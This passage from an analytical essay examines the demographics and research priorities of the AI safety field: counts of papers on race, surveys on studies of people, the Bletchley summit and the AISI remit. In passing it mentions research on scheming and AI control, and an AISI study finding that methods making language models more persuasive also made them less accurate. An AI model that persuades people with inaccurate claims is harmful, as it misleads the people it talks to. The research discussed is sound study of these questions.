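Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This can cause practical problems. Silva found papers showing that filters for toxic language and other attempts to make models behave well can harm users from ethnic minorities, especially speakers of African American English. These papers appeared as ethics research, so a researcher who reads only safety papers could easily miss them.

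Silva and Oduro say openly that they believe AI cannot be safe while racism against Black people continues, and that they accept an argument by Gebru and Émile Torres tracing the intellectual roots of AI safety to eugenics. Readers who reject these views can still use the counts, because Silva stated in advance which results would contradict the paper's expectations.

The definitions are a bigger problem. Silva classed most research on social bias in language models as ethics, so safety papers were bound to mention race less often. Silva acknowledges this and offers a check that does not depend on the classification. Of 254 papers from both fields that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Silva and Oduro also tested the labels by running samples through a second language model. One of the two researchers judged the cases where the models disagreed,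 and sided with the original label 73 per cent of the time. The labels are imperfect, but errors on that scale could hardly explain a gap as wide as 11 against 78 per cent.

It is harder to say whether the researchers' backgrounds explain the pattern. Silva classified papers rather than researchers, so the data cannot show whether authors from Oxbridge or EA studied different things from everyone else. The number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 in five years. EA groups can hardly have recruited that many authors, and many of them were presumably machine-learning researchers who had changed subject.

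Machine-learning research has similar habits. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes AI research as a whole as dominated by white and Asian, English-speaking men. It cites a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers in which the values expressed were overwhelmingly about performance, with few mentions of users' rights or ethical principles. Nearly all of Silva's safety papers (97 per cent) appeared at conferences on machine learning and language processing, compared with about two-thirds of the ethics papers. The other third of the ethics papers, about 1,445, appeared at three conferences devoted to ethics and society. Only about 444 ethics papers used studies of people, so those three conferences could account for the whole gap. A fairer test would compare safety and ethics papers from the same conferences.

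The topics also fit a machine-learning explanation better than an EA one. Almost three-quarters of the safety papers were about how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. Only 28 papers (1.3 per cent) covered keeping control of AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, the subjects one would expect longtermists to care about most. More of that work may appear on forums and in company reports, which Silva did not count.

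In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about why they don't do more studies of people. Survey respondents rated lack of time the biggest obstacle, at an average of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of money at 2.3. Preferring not to do such research averaged 1.3. One interviewee thought a purely computational paper cost less than $1,000, while another had lost the grant for an experiment on people that would have cost $300,000.

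The survey also asked how useful different methods would be for studying four risks, including human extinction. When a risk was serious and current, researchers who study AI in its social setting rated studies of people 0.74 points more useful than other methods. Technical researchers' preference for studies of people was 0.32 points weaker. The preference weakened by almost the same amount, 0.33 points, when the risk was in the future. A field focused on future disasters will therefore tend to study people less, even if social scientists run it. That is partly reasonable, because researchers cannot interview the victims of a disaster before it happens.

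But researchers' backgrounds sometimes affect their work. One interviewee told Bo and colleagues that she wanted her peers to accept her as a theorist, and feared they would think she was doing "'woman' research" if she studied people. In a group with more women, she might have chosen differently. AI ethics has blind spots too. Casper and colleagues note that Western fairness researchers often concentrate on race and gender, while in India caste, religion and language also divide people.

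### Who chooses the risks?

In Britain, the complaint about public policy peaked over the AI Safety Summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Two days before it began, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent him an open letter, coordinated by the Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. They objected that the summit left out the workers and communities most affected by AI, gave a few big companies too much influence and concentrated on remote risks of extinction. They wanted more attention for people who were already losing their jobs because of an algorithm's decision or being unfairly profiled when they applied for a loan.

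The letter's signatories objected that a small group had helped to choose which dangers the government took seriously, while people living with other dangers had no comparable say. They could have made this objection even if they thought every paper on AI extinction was excellent.

Defenders can answer that elected ministers called the summit and founded AISI, and that nobody expects a nuclear regulator's staff to resemble the public. Britain also has other bodies for discrimination and the misuse of personal data. These are good arguments for letting specialists test AI models, but they are less convincing about setting priorities, because ministers depend on specialists to tell them which risks are serious, and specialists naturally think of the ones they study.

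Critics of AISI gained another argument in February 2025, when ministers gave it its present name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said it was deeply concerned that bias was no longer part of AISI's remit. But it was ministers who announced the narrower remit, and effective altruists need not have been behind it.

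AISI has also studied how AI affects ordinary people. With university partners, it had about 77,000 British adults talk to 19 language models about political issues. The study, published in *Science* in 2025, found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. AISI has also surveyed the public about emotional reliance on AI, and about a third of respondents had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year. Silva's count left out journals and government reports, so it would have missed this work. These studies weaken the charge that AISI cares only about extinction, though they don't address harms such as unfair dismissal by an algorithm.

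### Being right early

Defenders make the strong counterargument that a small, cohesive group noticed a danger that larger, more varied groups had dismissed. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Eight years later, at Bletchley, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration saying that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Silva, a severe critic of the field, reports that the safety policies of leading AI companies now centre on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

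Taking up the subject before there was much evidence was also reasonable. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and that those successes helped engineers ignore warnings. Somebody has to think about disasters that have no precedent, and in 2012 it probably helped to have colleagues who took such work seriously.

Official concern is good evidence that the subject deserved serious study. It does not prove that the danger is as great as people in the field believe, especially as some of those advising governments came from the field. It is much weaker evidence that the field recruited well. If an employer hires only people who believe in a danger, and the danger turns out to be real, then everyone it hired was right about that, whatever their ability. They might still have picked the wrong methods, or missed other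 dangers that different recruits would have seen.

Defenders can credit the recruitment only if they show that a more varied group would have missed the danger or taken longer to act. That is plausible for variety of opinion, because a tiny institute that hired sceptics in 2012 might have spent years arguing about whether it should exist. It is much less plausible for class or schooling, since people do not need an Oxford education to worry about uncontrollable machines. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Silva quotes as ranking the threat of more intelligent machines above bias and discrimination, came to the subject through a long career in machine learning. But he did not begin warning the public prominently until 2023, when some of the early EA recruits had already worked on the problem for a decade.
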